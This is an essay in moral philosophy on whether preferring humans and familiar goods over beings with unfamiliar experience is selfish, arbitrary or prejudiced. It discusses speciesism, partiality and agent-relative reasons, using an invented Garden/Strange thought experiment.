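# Preferring human and familiar goods to unfamiliar forms of experience: selfishness, prejudice and partiality

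## What is preferred, and the three objections to preferring it

In moral philosophy, the preference for human and familiar goods is the wish that human beings, the pleasures they know and the natural world should continue, rather than be replaced by creatures whose experiences are good in ways no human can imagine. Philosophers have mostly argued about it in separate debates. Those who write about animals ask whether humans may put their own species first. Those who write about human enhancement worry that people might alter themselves until nothing they used to enjoy means anything to them, while environmental philosophers ask what a forest is worth apart from anyone's pleasure in it. Critics call the preference selfish, arbitrary or ignorant. Its defenders compare it to a parent's love for a child, or deny that anyone can judge value from outside human life.

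### Three different preferences

Some people care about who receives a benefit. If they had one dose of painkiller, and a human and a dog were in equal pain, they would treat the human. That choice does not commit them to any view about which pleasures are worth having. For example, a woman might want humans to get the good things but leave it to them to decide what those are. She might hope that her great-grandchildren will take up every available alteration of the brain, and not mind that she could not understand their pleasures.

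A music teacher might feel the opposite way. If he heard of a distant planet where nonhuman creatures sing in choirs and linger over dinner with their friends, he would be as glad as if they were human. But he would regret a universe with no singing in it, however content its inhabitants. He prefers familiar goods (the pleasures, activities and surroundings that humans know from their own experience) to unfamiliar experience (conscious experience of a kind no human has had and perhaps none could imagine).

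The great-grandmother and the music teacher would disagree about radical enhancement, which means raising human capacities far beyond their present limits. The beneficiaries would still be us, or at least our descendants, but the experiences would change. Agar (2010) opposes radical enhancement in *Humanity's End*. The philosopher Neil Levy describes Agar's central claim as a "species-relative conception of valuable experiences", which gives humans a strong reason to remain human. On that description, Agar doesn't quite share the music teacher's view either, since he thinks the value of an experience depends on the species of whoever has it.

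Another preference is for the natural world over what might replace it, and it need not involve anybody's pleasure. A conservationist with this preference may want an old forest to stand even where no hiker will ever see it, and would happily see human numbers fall to make room for it. Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Nonhuman Value*, survey theories that give species, ecosystems, diversity and natural beauty intrinsic value, or value for their own sake. They distinguish the view that the forest matters whatever anyone thinks of it from the view that it matters because beings with moral views care about it. On the second view, the reason it matters could disappear along with the people who care. Someone can hold the other two preferences without this one, such as a city dweller who would save humanity and its music but build over every wetland with an easy conscience.

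People treat the three as one because they lead to the same choices in ordinary life. For example, humans play the music, and they often like to play it somewhere with a view.

### The objections

One objection is that the preference is selfish, because humans who rank humans first are ranking themselves first. On this view, the preference is still selfish even though the group it favors is large.

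Critics also say that preferring humans is arbitrary. A species is a biological grouping, and they think belonging to one is no better a reason to favour someone than skin colour or sex, a comparison Peter Singer made famous. A similar objection applies to preferring familiar goods. Lowe remarks in *Speciesism* that humans value language, but that if we were bats we would probably value echolocation.

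The remaining objection is that this preference comes from ignorance. People who rank unfamiliar experience below music have heard music but have not had the experience, so they know only one of the two things they are comparing.

These objections do not apply equally to everyone. The conservationist who would like fewer people around is hard to call selfish, as is the music teacher, who has nothing to gain from choirs on another planet. The charge of ignorance applies fully to the music teacher but not to the great-grandmother, because she never ranked the experiences.

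### Partiality and the reasons behind it

Partiality is giving more weight to some individuals or things because of their connection to oneself. Lange (2022) gives two everyday examples, a person who keeps playing the drums although something else would be better from an impartial point of view, and a parent who believes she owes more to her own children than to unrelated people. Impartiality is giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. An emergency nurse is impartial when she treats the worst injury first, regardless of whose relative the patient is.

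Nobody is simply partial or impartial; we have to say between whom, and in what respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She prefers her own children to other people's, but is impartial among the five and among the candidates. These two kinds of impartiality also differ, since she judges the candidates on merit, and it would be strange to feed her children on that basis. Similarly, a person who favours human beings over everything else may be scrupulously fair among human beings.

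In 1793, William Godwin defended an extreme form of impartiality. He imagined a fire from which one can rescue either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings will benefit thousands, or a chambermaid. Godwin held that justice requires saving the archbishop, even if the chambermaid is one's own wife or mother, because he saw no magic in the word "my". Most people find this hard to accept, and they would think a parent monstrous if she regarded her child as merely one among millions. A middle position holds that impartial principles themselves leave room for favouritism. Everybody, including children, may have reason to accept a rule telling all parents to look after their own children. It is much less clear whether everybody would have reason to accept a rule telling each species to look after its own.

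Philosophers often state the contrast in terms of reasons. An agent-neutral reason is one that everyone has alike, such as "this would reduce suffering". An agent-relative reason is one whose statement refers back to the person who has it, such as "she is my daughter". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates Thomas Nagel's version of the distinction with a phone call to a friend, which two principles could support:

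- If an act will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote it.
- If an act will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote it.

The letter *p* stands for whoever has the reason. If the principle about "someone" is the only one that applies, the friendship is incidental, and a call that would please a stranger just as much is equally worth making. In the principle about friends, *p* also appears in the condition, so the reason changes with the person. Ethical egoism, the theory that a person has reason to do only what promotes his own welfare, is agent-relative in this sense, but so is the duty to a friend or a child. Showing that a person's reasons refer to himself is therefore not enough to show that he is selfish.

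### "They matter less" and "I have more reason to help mine"

A being has moral status if its interests count for that being's own sake. A man who stops kicking his dog only because the barking annoys his neighbors is not treating the dog as having moral status. Welfare is how well a life goes for the being who lives it. A miserable novelist whose books delight millions may have very low welfare but a life of great value to others.

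"They matter less" and "I have more reason to help mine" sound alike but are different claims. The first means that the others have lower status or that their interests weigh less, and if it is true, it is true for everybody. The second is about the speaker's ties, and it can be true even if everyone has equal status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* illustrates this with killing. A father who killed his own son might act even more wrongly than if he had killed a neighbour's boy, although both boys have equal status, because he would also be violating a special duty that he has as a father.

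The same entry offers a useful test, which is to ask someone who favours humans whether an intelligent Martian with no ties to either side should favour humans too. Reasons that come from moral status bind every moral agent, including the Martian. If she says yes, she thinks the others matter less, or at least that less is at stake for them. If she says no, she is appealing to partiality, and it is hard to see how she could then deny the others the right to put their own kind first. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams relies on a related contrast between being more important to us and being more important, period.

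The words "or that less is at stake" matter because Singer and Jeff McMahan both hold that death is a much smaller loss for most animals than for an ordinary adult human. Anyone who agrees has a stronger reason to rescue the human than to rescue the rabbit, even if they don't assign the rabbit a lower status or feel any loyalty to the human.

Speciesism is giving more weight to the interests of members of one species than to the similar interests of members of another. An inspector who reports a bruised horse but ignores an equally bruised pig is speciesist. The favoured species need not be one's own; Lowe mentions ranking cats over cows.

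Authors disagree on whether speciesism should be wrong by definition. Horta (2010), in *What Is Speciesism?*, defines it as *unjustified* disadvantageous consideration or treatment, which makes "justified speciesism" a contradiction. Albersmeier (2021) also wants the word to condemn, with "speciescentrism" as the descriptive term, and argues that removing wrongness from the definition of speciesism does the same harm as removing it from the definition of racism or sexism. Lowe uses a neutral definition to leave open whether speciesism is justified, and Fjellstrom (2002), in *Specifying Speciesism*, sought a concept that both parties could accept. The neutral sense is better for this dispute because, under the other, a defender of favouring humans will deny that her view is speciesism, and the same argument will start again under a new name.

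Anthropocentrism, roughly as Owe and colleagues define it, is the view that only human beings, or human interests, matter for their own sake. A town council that protects a marsh solely because it keeps the cellars dry is reasoning anthropocentrically. *Antropocentrismo y especismo* defines the term more loosely, so that an anthropocentrist may give nonhuman interests some weight, but not full weight. It adds that writers commonly treat "anthropocentrism" and "speciesism" as synonyms. The two are worth distinguishing, because the inspector with a soft spot for horses is a speciesist but not an anthropocentrist, and a person can put humans first while believing that animals matter a great deal.

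### Garden and Strange

Two imagined worlds, made up for this text, illustrate the disagreement with numbers. Garden has 10 billion human beings, each at a welfare of 50, with forests and music. Strange has 10 billion beings whose experience no human can imagine. Their welfare is 50 each in one version, 60 in another and 500 in a third. Both worlds share a scale on which zero is a life neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. Whether anybody could build such a scale across minds so different is a serious question, and it is central to the objection from ignorance. Because the example stipulates the numbers, nobody who picks Garden over Strange at 60 can justify the choice by saying that the beings of Strange are worse off.

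When Garden and Strange are both at 50, each contains 500 billion units of welfare, and a preference for Garden may be only a tie-breaker. Choosing Garden gives up 100 billion units if Strange is at 60, and 4,500 billion if Strange is at 500. Suppose someone adds up welfare but multiplies each unit of human welfare by a weight *w*. She prefers Garden to Strange at 60 only if 50*w* > 60, so *w* must exceed 1.2. If Strange is at 500, *w* must exceed 10.

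The arithmetic does not settle what *w* stands for. If *w* reflects the belief that the beings of Strange matter less, the Martian should use the same figure. If it reflects her ties to other humans, a being from Strange may apply its own weight in the opposite direction. The conservationist does not need *w*, because she can count everyone's welfare equally and hold that the forests have a value of their own. That value would have to exceed 100 billion units of welfare in the one case and 4,500 billion in the other, and the second figure is a very high value to place on forests.

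Someone who chooses Garden over Strange may want its humans, its familiar goods or its forests. Changing one feature at a time helps show which preference is behind the choice. If nonhuman creatures lived in Garden and enjoyed the same friendships and music, the music teacher would still be content, but the great-grandmother would lose interest. She might well prefer Strange if its beings turned out to be humanity's remote descendants. The conservationist would object much less to Strange if it had forests, even if its inhabitants never noticed them.

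It also matters what the chooser does to get the world she prefers. She might be *creating* one of the worlds when neither exists yet. Nobody loses a life by that decision, which makes this the cleanest test of what she prefers, but nobody in Garden is her friend or neighbour, so partiality has little basis beyond a shared kind. She might be *saving* one when both exist, a disaster threatens both, and she has time to save only one. Or she might be *destroying* one to make room for the other.

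Refusing to destroy Garden for the sake of Strange at 500 is poor evidence of a preference for human beings, because the refusal may rest on an objection to killing that has nothing to do with humans or music. On the usual account of the highest degree of moral status, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, there is a very stringent presumption against killing those who have it, even to save several others, and perhaps only an enormous number of lives could override it. The reason to rescue them is weaker and easier to override. Someone who grants the beings of Strange that status might refuse just as firmly to destroy Strange to create a Garden. She shows that she favours one of the worlds only if her answer changes when the two trade places.

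## Whether the preference is selfish

The critic suspects that someone who picks Garden over Strange is looking after her own kind. Humans enjoy music and friendship, humans would lose out if these disappeared, and humans ranked them highest. If aristocrats announced that ancient lineage was the best thing a person could have, we would suspect them of looking after themselves, even if each sincerely admired the others' lineages. The suspicion remains even if she would give up a great deal for other humans. Soldiers give up their lives for countries that are seizing a neighbour's land, and in 1932 the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr remarked that patriotism turns the unselfishness of individuals into the egoism of nations.

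The critic can also be suspicious of love in general. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, quotes the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch as saying that people's love is, more often than not, an assertion of self. LibreTexts' *Enquiry VII* says a parent can think of herself as a Narrow Self, whose interests may clash with her children's, or as an Extended Self, which forms a unit with them so that their good is also hers. The critic only has to extend the self to the whole species to get egoism practised by a group.

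### Whose desire it is and what it is for

In his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), the English clergyman Joseph Butler argued against people who traced all human action to self-love. He granted that when a man acts on a desire, both the desire and any pleasure he gets from satisfying it are his own. But this is true of every desire, so we can't use it to identify the selfish ones. Whether a desire is selfish depends on what it is for. Hunger is for food, self-love is for one's own happiness, and compassion is for the relief of somebody else's distress. Butler added that the pleasure can't explain the desire, because a man who didn't already care about his neighbour would get no pleasure from the neighbour's recovery.

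On Butler's view, a human's preference for Garden is selfish only if she wants Garden for what she will get out of it. This is a limited defence, because a desire can be unselfish and still be bad. Butler observed that a man bent on revenge may ruin himself to hurt an enemy, which he would never do out of self-love.

In *Egoism and altruism*, an essay in *Problems of the Self*, Williams distinguishes desires in a similar way, by whether a person has to mention himself to state what he wants. The egoist typically has what Williams calls I-desires, such as the desire that he himself should be rich or safe. Other desires don't involve the person who has them. Williams's example is a man who wants chimpanzees to hold a tea party in a cathedral, simply because it would be such a striking event. He doesn't want it for his own benefit or anyone else's, so the desire is neither egoistic nor altruistic.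 The music teacher's wish that there should be singing somewhere in the universe is similar. "I want to live in Garden" is an I-desire, while "I want there to be a Garden" is not.

### Concern for one's own

Many people who prefer Garden would say that they want *their* kind to go on, and that reason does refer to themselves. C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher, calls this sort of concern self-referential altruism in *Self and others* (1971). It is altruism because the person wants others to do well for their own sake, sometimes sacrificing a great deal for them, and it is self-referential because he picks them out by their relation to him. Suppose a father gives a kidney to his daughter when a stranger on the same ward needs it more. He isn't an egoist, because he gives up a kidney for her sake, but he isn't impartially benevolent either, or he would have given it to the stranger. Broad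 thought that common-sense morality was largely of this type, with more urgent duties to parents, children and fellow countrymen than to everyone else.

The charge of group egoism relies heavily on the assumption that a motive must be either selfish or impartial, but most of what people do for each other is neither. A critic can still call the father selfish for giving his daughter a kidney, by counting her as part of his Extended Self, but calling an act selfish in that sense is no longer a criticism. The critic needs to identify something other than selfishness that makes favouring one's own species wrong when favouring one's daughter is not.

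The clearest test is the choice of someone who will be dead before Garden exists. Suppose a woman of ninety, with no children and no belief in an afterlife, has the deciding vote on whether Garden or Strange at 60 will come into being in three hundred years, and she votes for Garden.

A determined critic will say that she votes for Garden because she enjoys the thought of it tonight. To check this, we could offer her a drug on the condition that she votes for Strange. The drug would make her forget how she voted and spend her remaining years certain that Garden is coming, slightly more content about it than she would otherwise have been. If she wants the pleasant thought, she should accept, because she gets more of it. If she refuses, she wants Garden itself.

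The critic might also say that getting what she wants is good for her even after her death, as some theories of welfare imply. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if self-interest is just the satisfaction of all one's preferences, then all intentional action is self-interested. Psychological egoism, the theory that people only ever pursue their own good, becomes trivially true. On that definition, the woman would have been just as self-interested if she had preferred Strange and voted for it, so the critic can't use it against people who prefer Garden.

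The test can miss some self-centred motives. She might want Garden because its people will read her poems and the beings of Strange will not, which is self-centred even though she will be dead by then. We could check for this by telling her that nobody in Garden will have heard of her and seeing whether she changes her vote. The test also does little to answer the comparison with patriotism, because the people who benefit from her vote are still human, so she may be unfair to outsiders even if she isn't selfish.

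### From human valuers to human interests

There is a more theoretical reason for thinking that every human ranking must be selfish in the end. Humans do the ranking, so how could the ranking serve anyone else? Richard and Val Routley were among the founders of environmental philosophy, and they took this reasoning apart in 1979. Their opponents were not critics of human selfishness but philosophers who welcomed the conclusion, and who held that no coherent ethics could be organised around anything except human interests. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, set out the argument roughly like this:

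- What is valuable depends on how valuers rank things.
- How valuers rank things depends on the valuers' interests.
- The valuers are human beings.
- Therefore, what is valuable depends on human interests.

The Routleys call this the Group Selfishness argument, and they accept that its conclusion follows from its premises. Some of the premises need repair. People can prefer what they consider less valuable, as smokers often do, so it would be better to talk about value rankings than preferences. Some valuers may also not be human, and some humans, such as newborn babies, are not valuers. The Routleys think these problems can be fixed, for example by replacing "human beings" with "persons", but they reject the premise that valuers' rankings depend on valuers' interests.

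The Routleys compare the argument to a familiar one for psychological egoism to show what is wrong with it. People act on their own preferences, and their preferences always reflect their self-interest, so people always act out of self-interest. Most philosophers reject this because a person's preferences can be her own without being for her own benefit, and altruists are the obvious counterexample. The Routleys find it curious that philosophers who reject this argument about individuals still accept the same argument about groups. A group can also have preferences that go against its own interests. For example, present-day humans would benefit from strip-mining the wilderness and having plenty of oil and whale meat now, but some humans campaign against this, often not merely for the sake of future people.

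Without the premise about interests, we cannot validly infer that values serve human interests from the fact that they come from human valuers. A jury decides the verdict, but it doesn't follow that the verdict is for the jury's benefit. Hyde (2018), in *Is There a Need for Intrinsic Values in Conservation Biology?*, reads the Routleys this way and separates the source of value from its locus. Even if all value comes from human valuing, the thing that has the value may be a nonhuman animal, such as a cassowary.

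People often try to save the premise by stretching the word "interests". The Routleys imagine an environmentalist who works to preserve a wilderness he never expects to see. Someone could insist that he benefits from just knowing it exists, or that valuing it is itself an interest of his. If "interests" includes everything a person values, the premise is true, but the conclusion is only that values depend on what valuers value, which nobody would dispute. The conclusion is substantial if "interests" means advantages, but then the premise is false. The argument seems persuasive because people can easily switch between the two meanings without noticing.

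The Routleys also deny that the only alternative is values unconnected to any valuer, because people can value a forest for its own sake.

This counts against defending Garden on the ground that humans can't help ranking things for human benefit, and equally against inferring that the ninety-year-old is selfish because she is human.

The Routleys object to class chauvinism, which they define as substantially inferior treatment of items outside a class, without sufficient justification. Like Horta's definition of speciesism, this makes chauvinism unjustified by definition, so we can't tell whether someone who prefers Garden is a chauvinist until we know whether her reasons are good. The Routleys mostly have in mind a strong form, in which nonhumans matter only as far as they serve human purposes. A woman who multiplies human welfare by 1.3 still gives the beings of Strange a lot of weight,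 so at most she holds a weaker form, which the Routleys call the Greater Value Thesis. It holds that other beings count, but humans invariably count for more. The Routleys object to this too, saying that if a boat has room for one more, the thesis obliges us to save Adolf Hitler rather than a wombat that has lived a decent and kindly life. That is a good objection to a rule without exceptions, but someone who only generally favours humans can make an exception and save the wombat.

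### Baxter and the penguins

William Baxter, an American law professor, accepted the word "selfish". His 1974 book *People or Penguins* is about how much pollution a society should allow. Scientists had warned that the pesticide DDT was harming penguins, and Baxter replied that damage to penguins is irrelevant unless it matters to people, for instance because they enjoy watching penguins walk about on rocks. He conceded that this was "undeniably selfish" but maintained that it was the only tenable place to start. The selfishness he defended was on behalf of humans as a group. He wanted every person to count, which could easily mean a factory owner losing profits to protect other people's health.

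Baxter's position is consistent. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that egoism contradicts itself, because if my happiness is good then everybody ought to promote it, and the egoist says they shouldn't. Shaver (2022), in *The Decline of Egoism*, reports Broad's reply that an egoist can agree that equally pleasant states of mind are equally good, whoever has them, and still hold that each person is properly concerned only with his own. Baxter could make the same argument about species, admitting that a penguin's pleasure is as good as a person's but denying that it is our proper concern. Like anyone who appeals to partiality, he would then have to accept the same argument from the beings of Strange about our pleasure.

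Shaver thinks the better argument against egoism is what he calls the grounds objection, which he traces to the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard. It holds that a person's own interest is not the only thing that can justify an action or make it right. The objection works at least as well against Baxter. If a man is about to set fire to a penguin, the pain it will feel seems to be a reason to stop him, whether or not any human would be upset.

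Baxter had several reasons for starting where he did. He believed most people actually think and act this way. He expected other species to do reasonably well as a result, since humans depend on them and both need clean air. He also couldn't see how anyone would administer a different system, because penguins don't vote and somebody would have to decide how much each penguin counted.

The Routleys, who were attacking views like his but not his book, argue that most people's agreement that human interests come first is poor evidence, because the people agreeing are the ones who benefit. The administrative problem is real, but babies don't vote either, and courts and guardians manage to give some weight to their interests. These practical reasons also don't apply to Strange. Its beings might be able to vote, and when only one of the two worlds can exist, what is good for humans isn't also good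 for them.

The Routleys also ask why human benefit should be the goal from which everything else gets its value. If there is no answer, the choice of goal looks arbitrary. If the answer is that humans are special because they produce art and civilisation, then art and civilisation are valuable in themselves, and not everything gets its value from serving humans. They find this problem in the work of the philosopher John Passmore. Someone who defends Garden by pointing to its music has to be careful too, because if music makes humans worth preferring, it would presumably also make a choir of nonhumans worth preferring.

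### What Hayward thinks the critics get wrong

Hayward (1997), in *Anthropocentrism*, thinks that critics of human-centredness have found some real faults but given them a misleading name. He agrees that it is arbitrary to say that hurting humans is wrong because they can suffer, yet allow people to hurt other creatures that can suffer. He also agrees that it is wrong to value other beings only for their usefulness. He calls such faults speciesism, using the word in the sense that makes it wrong by definition. Human chauvinism, which he finds harder to identify, is a disposition to keep specifying the relevant differences in ways that favour humans.

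Hayward thinks the critics misunderstand the analogy between being human-centred and being self-centred. People may need some self-love before they can love others, and humans who can't treat each other decently are unlikely to treat other species better. The word "anthropocentrism" also suggests that people care too much about humans, and Hayward thinks a glance around the world refutes this. Poachers who hunt a species to extinction serve themselves, and most other humans would probably condemn them. People who make money by clearing a forest harm the indigenous people who live in it. Even the benefits of animal experiments may go only to patients who can pay for the drug.

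This is a good reply to people who blame humanity in general for what a logging company does. It is less useful to someone choosing between Garden and Strange, because there the benefits go to the whole human population, and Hayward would still call it speciesism to favour humans for an arbitrary reason.

He also argues that some human-centredness is unavoidable. Humans have to start from values they already recognise, and if something resembled no human case at all, calling it valuable would give them no idea what to do about it. But a person who applies human benchmarks consistently may still find that an animal's vital interest outweighs a trivial human one.

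Hayward is less convincing about rocks and rivers. He says that the arguments for leaving them undisturbed are almost always aesthetic or spiritual, and that these can't be separated from human-centred concerns. Perhaps only humans care about the beauty of a mountain, but someone can value a thing without benefiting from it. The Routleys' environmentalist, for example, gets nothing out of the wilderness he values.

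### Where the charge sticks

Some people who favour humans do deserve to be called selfish. The simplest case is someone who gains at another's expense. Suppose that both worlds exist, and a man who owns a mine in Garden wants to destroy Strange for its ore. He may talk about the future of humanity, but unlike the ninety-year-old, he wants Garden to win because he would profit from it.

Other people gain nothing themselves but want their group to have more than its fair share. Suppose Garden and Strange both exist at a welfare of 50 and share a supply of energy. The humans could take more of it, which would raise Garden to 60 and lower Strange to 20. Humans would gain 100 billion units of welfare and the others would lose 300 billion, so taking the energy increases total weighted welfare only if the weight *w* on human welfare is more than 3. A woman whose weight is 1.5 would choose Garden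 over Strange at 60, but she could not approve of taking the energy. If she supports it anyway, her stated loyalty to humans doesn't justify it. Even a weight above 3 might not be enough, because partiality seems to allow people more freedom in giving than in taking. For example, a mother may read bedtime stories only to her own children, but she may not give them other children's lunches.

If the woman who supports the grab will be dead before the energy arrives, "unfair" describes her better than "selfish" does. A critic can also call her unfair without knowing her motives.

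Motives matter when someone picks a standard because it favours her own group. Imagine a man who says that Garden is better because humans have language. When he hears that the beings of Strange have a richer language, he says that humour is what really matters. When he learns that they are funny too, he switches to the awareness of death. The Routleys collected several dozen features that people might use in this way, and asked why the qualification should be the ability to reason rather than the ability to mix concrete, which is far more conspicuous in modern society.

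The correct standard might favour humans, so a standard isn't suspicious just because it does. The man reveals his bias by dropping each standard as soon as somebody else meets it. Hayward admits that this kind of bias is hard to prove, because someone honestly trying to make a definition more precise can look much the same.

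## Whether species membership is an arbitrary ground

A preference can be unselfish and still have no good reason behind it. If a woman left her fortune to people with red hair, she would gain nothing, but we would still want to know why red hair mattered. Critics think favouring humans is similarly arbitrary.

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" around 1970. Fjellstrom finds it in Ryder's 1971 essay "Experiments on Animals", which claimed that no single criterion distinguishes all the so-called species from each other. By 1975 Ryder had dropped that claim and relied on comparing speciesism with racism, because he saw in both the same selfish disregard for the suffering of others. Peter Singer borrowed the word for a book review in 1973 and then for *Animal Liberation* (1975), which made it widely known.

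### Singer's argument

The philosopher François Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, sets out Singer's argument like this:

1. Like interests deserve equal consideration.
2. If so, a nonhuman's interests deserve the same consideration as a human's equal interests.
3. Therefore, a nonhuman's interests deserve the same consideration as a human's equal interests.

Jaquet imagines a human called Hugh, who likes listening to Chopin, and a pig called Pete, who likes wallowing in mud. If the music improves Hugh's life exactly as much as the mud improves Pete's, their interests are equal, and putting Hugh first because he is human violates Singer's principle.

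Equal consideration doesn't require identical treatment. The English philosopher Mary Midgley thought species was unlike race because you can't look after an animal without knowing its species. Even closely related species may need different bedding, temperatures and company. Horta replies that a patient with a liver disease and a patient with an equally serious heart condition need different drugs, but neither patient's recovery matters more. Midgley is right that we have to know an animal's species to know what it needs, but that doesn't determine how much its needs count.

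Singer supports his principle by appealing to human equality. People differ in intelligence, strength and every other capacity, so "all humans are equal" can't be a description of them. He takes it to be the moral rule that we should give equal weight to equal interests. Racists and sexists break this rule, and Singer thinks speciesists break it in the same way.

But Jaquet points out that a narrower rule, which gives equal weight to the equal interests of all *human beings*, would explain human equality just as well. Someone who held this rule could consistently condemn racism and still ignore the pig. To persuade her to accept the wider rule, Singer would first have to show that the boundary of the species is as arbitrary as the boundary of a race, which is the conclusion he was arguing for.

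*Slandering Speciesism*, which defends the view that Singer attacks, raises a different objection to the analogy with racism. Most people believe that being human is enough for full moral standing, but hardly anyone has thought it necessary. Audiences readily recognise the crowd in the *Star Wars* cantina as their moral equals. If this is all that people believe, it gives them no reason to prefer Garden, because the beings of Strange might qualify for full standing in some other way. Williams, who thinks that "she is human" can be a good reason by itself, also rejects the comparison with racism.

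### Species and the traits that go with it

Some people think that being human matters in itself, while others think that humans matter more because they can reason, talk or reflect on their own lives. James Rachels called these views unqualified and qualified speciesism. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks compare them to two sexist employers. One hires men because they are men, and the other because he thinks men have the traits the job needs. Horta thinks it is misleading to speak of two kinds of speciesism. Both employers turn women away and differ only in how they defend doing so.

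Few philosophers rely on species membership alone. Jaquet (2024), in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, argues against doing so with an image from the biologist Richard Dawkins. A man holds his father's hand, the father holds the grandfather's, and so on back to an ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees. Another line of hands leads from that ancestor to a living chimpanzee. Wherever we said the human species began, we could just as well have said one generation earlier, and Jaquet thinks how much someone counts can't depend on an arbitrary choice.

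This argument isn't very convincing, because a blurred boundary can still be important. The capacity to suffer presumably developed gradually too, and Jaquet agrees that it matters a great deal. Also, if the beings of Strange evolved on another planet, no chain of ancestors connects them to us.

People who appeal to traits face what philosophers used to call the argument from marginal cases. Horta prefers "the argument from species overlap", because the people it mentions are no less human than anyone else. It goes roughly like this:

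1. A trait can justify favouring all humans over all other animals only if it is morally relevant, every human has it and no other animal does.
2. For any morally relevant trait, some humans lack it or some other animals have it.
3. Therefore, no trait justifies favouring all humans over all other animals.

The abilities said to set humans apart from animals are missing in some humans and present in some animals. Newborn babies and people with some severe brain injuries can't reason, psychopaths lack a moral sense, pigs are self-aware, and crows use tools. Someone who says we may experiment on rabbits because they can't reason has to explain why we may not experiment on babies. Horta applies the same argument to relationships. If moral importance depended on human affection, a person nobody loved would count for less than a dog many people loved.

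The argument doesn't establish that rabbits matter as much as babies, because a person could accept it and conclude instead that babies matter as little as rabbits, though almost nobody wants to. It also has to be made separately for each trait, and it doesn't work against traits that nobody can observe. For example, the philosopher Carl Cohen held that all humans, including those who can't reason, have a rational essence, and it is hard to see how anyone would look for a counterexample.

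Horta argues more generally that only the capacity to be benefited or harmed should be morally relevant, because no other trait determines whether a being can be benefited or harmed. He admits that this assumes that what is morally relevant must match what makes benefit and harm possible. Even if we grant that assumption, the argument seems better at showing who counts than how much they count. A person might think that everyone who can suffer counts, but that a murderer's suffering counts for less.

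Jaquet's own argument against appeals to traits is that a trait can only justify discriminating on the basis of *that* trait. He imagines a planet where all the bald inhabitants are miserable and all the hairy ones are happy. If misery is a good reason for extra help, a man acts well when he helps the bald people because they are miserable, but not when he helps them because they are bald, even though he helps the same people either way. Similarly, people who favour humans because they are human can't justify it afterwards by pointing to humans' capacity for reason or language.

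Jaquet concedes that someone could respond by changing her reason for favouring humans to their rational essence. His principle doesn't rule that out, so it works better as a criticism of why people favour humans than of the favouring itself.

### Kagan's dilemma

In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) doubts Singer's charge, which he had long found compelling. He objects that the phrase "like interests" could mean two things, and that Singer's argument fails on either reading.

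If two interests are alike when they make an equal difference to welfare, then the principle of equal consideration looks false. Kagan imagines two prisoners who are equally miserable for the same length of time, one innocent and the other justly punished for a horrible crime. Many people think the innocent prisoner's suffering matters more.

Now suppose two interests are alike only when they are alike in every morally relevant way. Nobody will dispute the principle on this reading, but a speciesist can accept it and add that being human is morally relevant. Singer can apply the principle to pigs only by assuming that being human is not morally relevant, which begs the question.

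Singer answered that he meant equal welfare, and that we should punish criminals because punishment deters other crimes. Jaquet replies that deterrence is irrelevant to Kagan's question, which was whether a guilty man's pain matters less. Jaquet adds that most people also give extra weight to the worse off, and think that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers.

To allow for parental partiality, Singer could weaken his principle to the claim that equal interests matter equally *absolutely*. A father could then put his daughter first without claiming that she has higher status than other children. But by the same reasoning humans could put humans first, a position philosophers call indexical speciesism. This weaker principle would still count against a woman who chooses Garden because she thinks the beings of Strange matter less, but not against the great-grandmother if she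 says only that humans are *her* kind.

Kagan also denies that speciesism has to be a prejudice. He thinks a belief is prejudiced if someone holds it on evidence that she would normally consider inadequate. Racists do this when they accept flimsy evidence about intelligence. A speciesist may simply have a moral intuition that humans count for more, and if she trusts her intuitions about other matters, Kagan doesn't think she is prejudiced. This test seems too easy to pass, because a racist who had a strong intuition that white people count for more, and who generally trusted his intuitions, would pass it too.

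Director (2020), in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, gives another defence of Kagan's conclusion. Able, well-informed and sincere philosophers disagree about speciesism. If a critic regards a speciesist as her equal in all these respects, she can't consistently think him irrational, dismissive of the evidence and ill-intentioned, which are the faults Director associates with prejudice. The argument requires these faults to be necessary for prejudice, not just sufficient, as Director says, because otherwise someone could lack them and still be prejudiced. Well-meaning people do seem able to have prejudices. Horta mentions a person who believes racism is wrong but unknowingly hurts others with racist expressions.

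### Modal personism

Kagan suspects that most of us aren't speciesists. When Lex Luthor tries to kill Superman with Kryptonite, nobody in the audience thinks it matters less because Superman isn't human. Kagan thinks we actually care about whether someone is a *modal person*, a being who is rational and self-aware or could have been. He calls this view modal personism.

The view offers a neat answer to the argument from marginal cases without appealing to species. A man who can't reason because he suffered brain damage before birth could have been able to if things had gone differently, whereas a rabbit could not. On this view, he therefore has a higher status than the rabbit, and so does Superman, although he isn't human.

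Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, describes two women with equally severe mental disabilities. Grace's resulted from an accident to the embryo, while Jane's has a genetic cause. Only Grace could have been rational and self-aware, so modal personism puts Jane much closer to a pig in moral status. Kagan shares the intuition that Jane's interests matter less than Grace's, but he acknowledges that others may not. Jaquet has asked around and found nobody who shares it.

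Jaquet also adapts an example in which scientists invent a therapy that would make a fish rational and self-aware, but people only ever use it on humans. Every untreated fish could then have been a person. It would be odd if a trout became our moral equal because somebody had invented a treatment it will never receive.

Jeff McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'* (2015), questions what "could have been" means here. He agrees that a person, once she exists, could survive a terrible brain injury. But he thinks it is quite different to suppose that a person could have come into existence with an organism that lacked the genes for a suitable brain. If he is right, we can't just imagine Jane with better genes and say that *she* would have been a person, because we may have imagined somebody else.

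It is also unclear why unrealised possibilities should matter, since a man who could have been king has no claim to the palace. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* expresses doubt that anyone can give the view a rationale beyond brute intuition, and Kagan himself is not confident that anyone can adequately defend it. He also suggests that an individual might count for more because the typical adults of her species are persons. This would protect Jane, but Singer remarks in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) that natural law philosophers commonly defend that view and that critics have already written about it at length.

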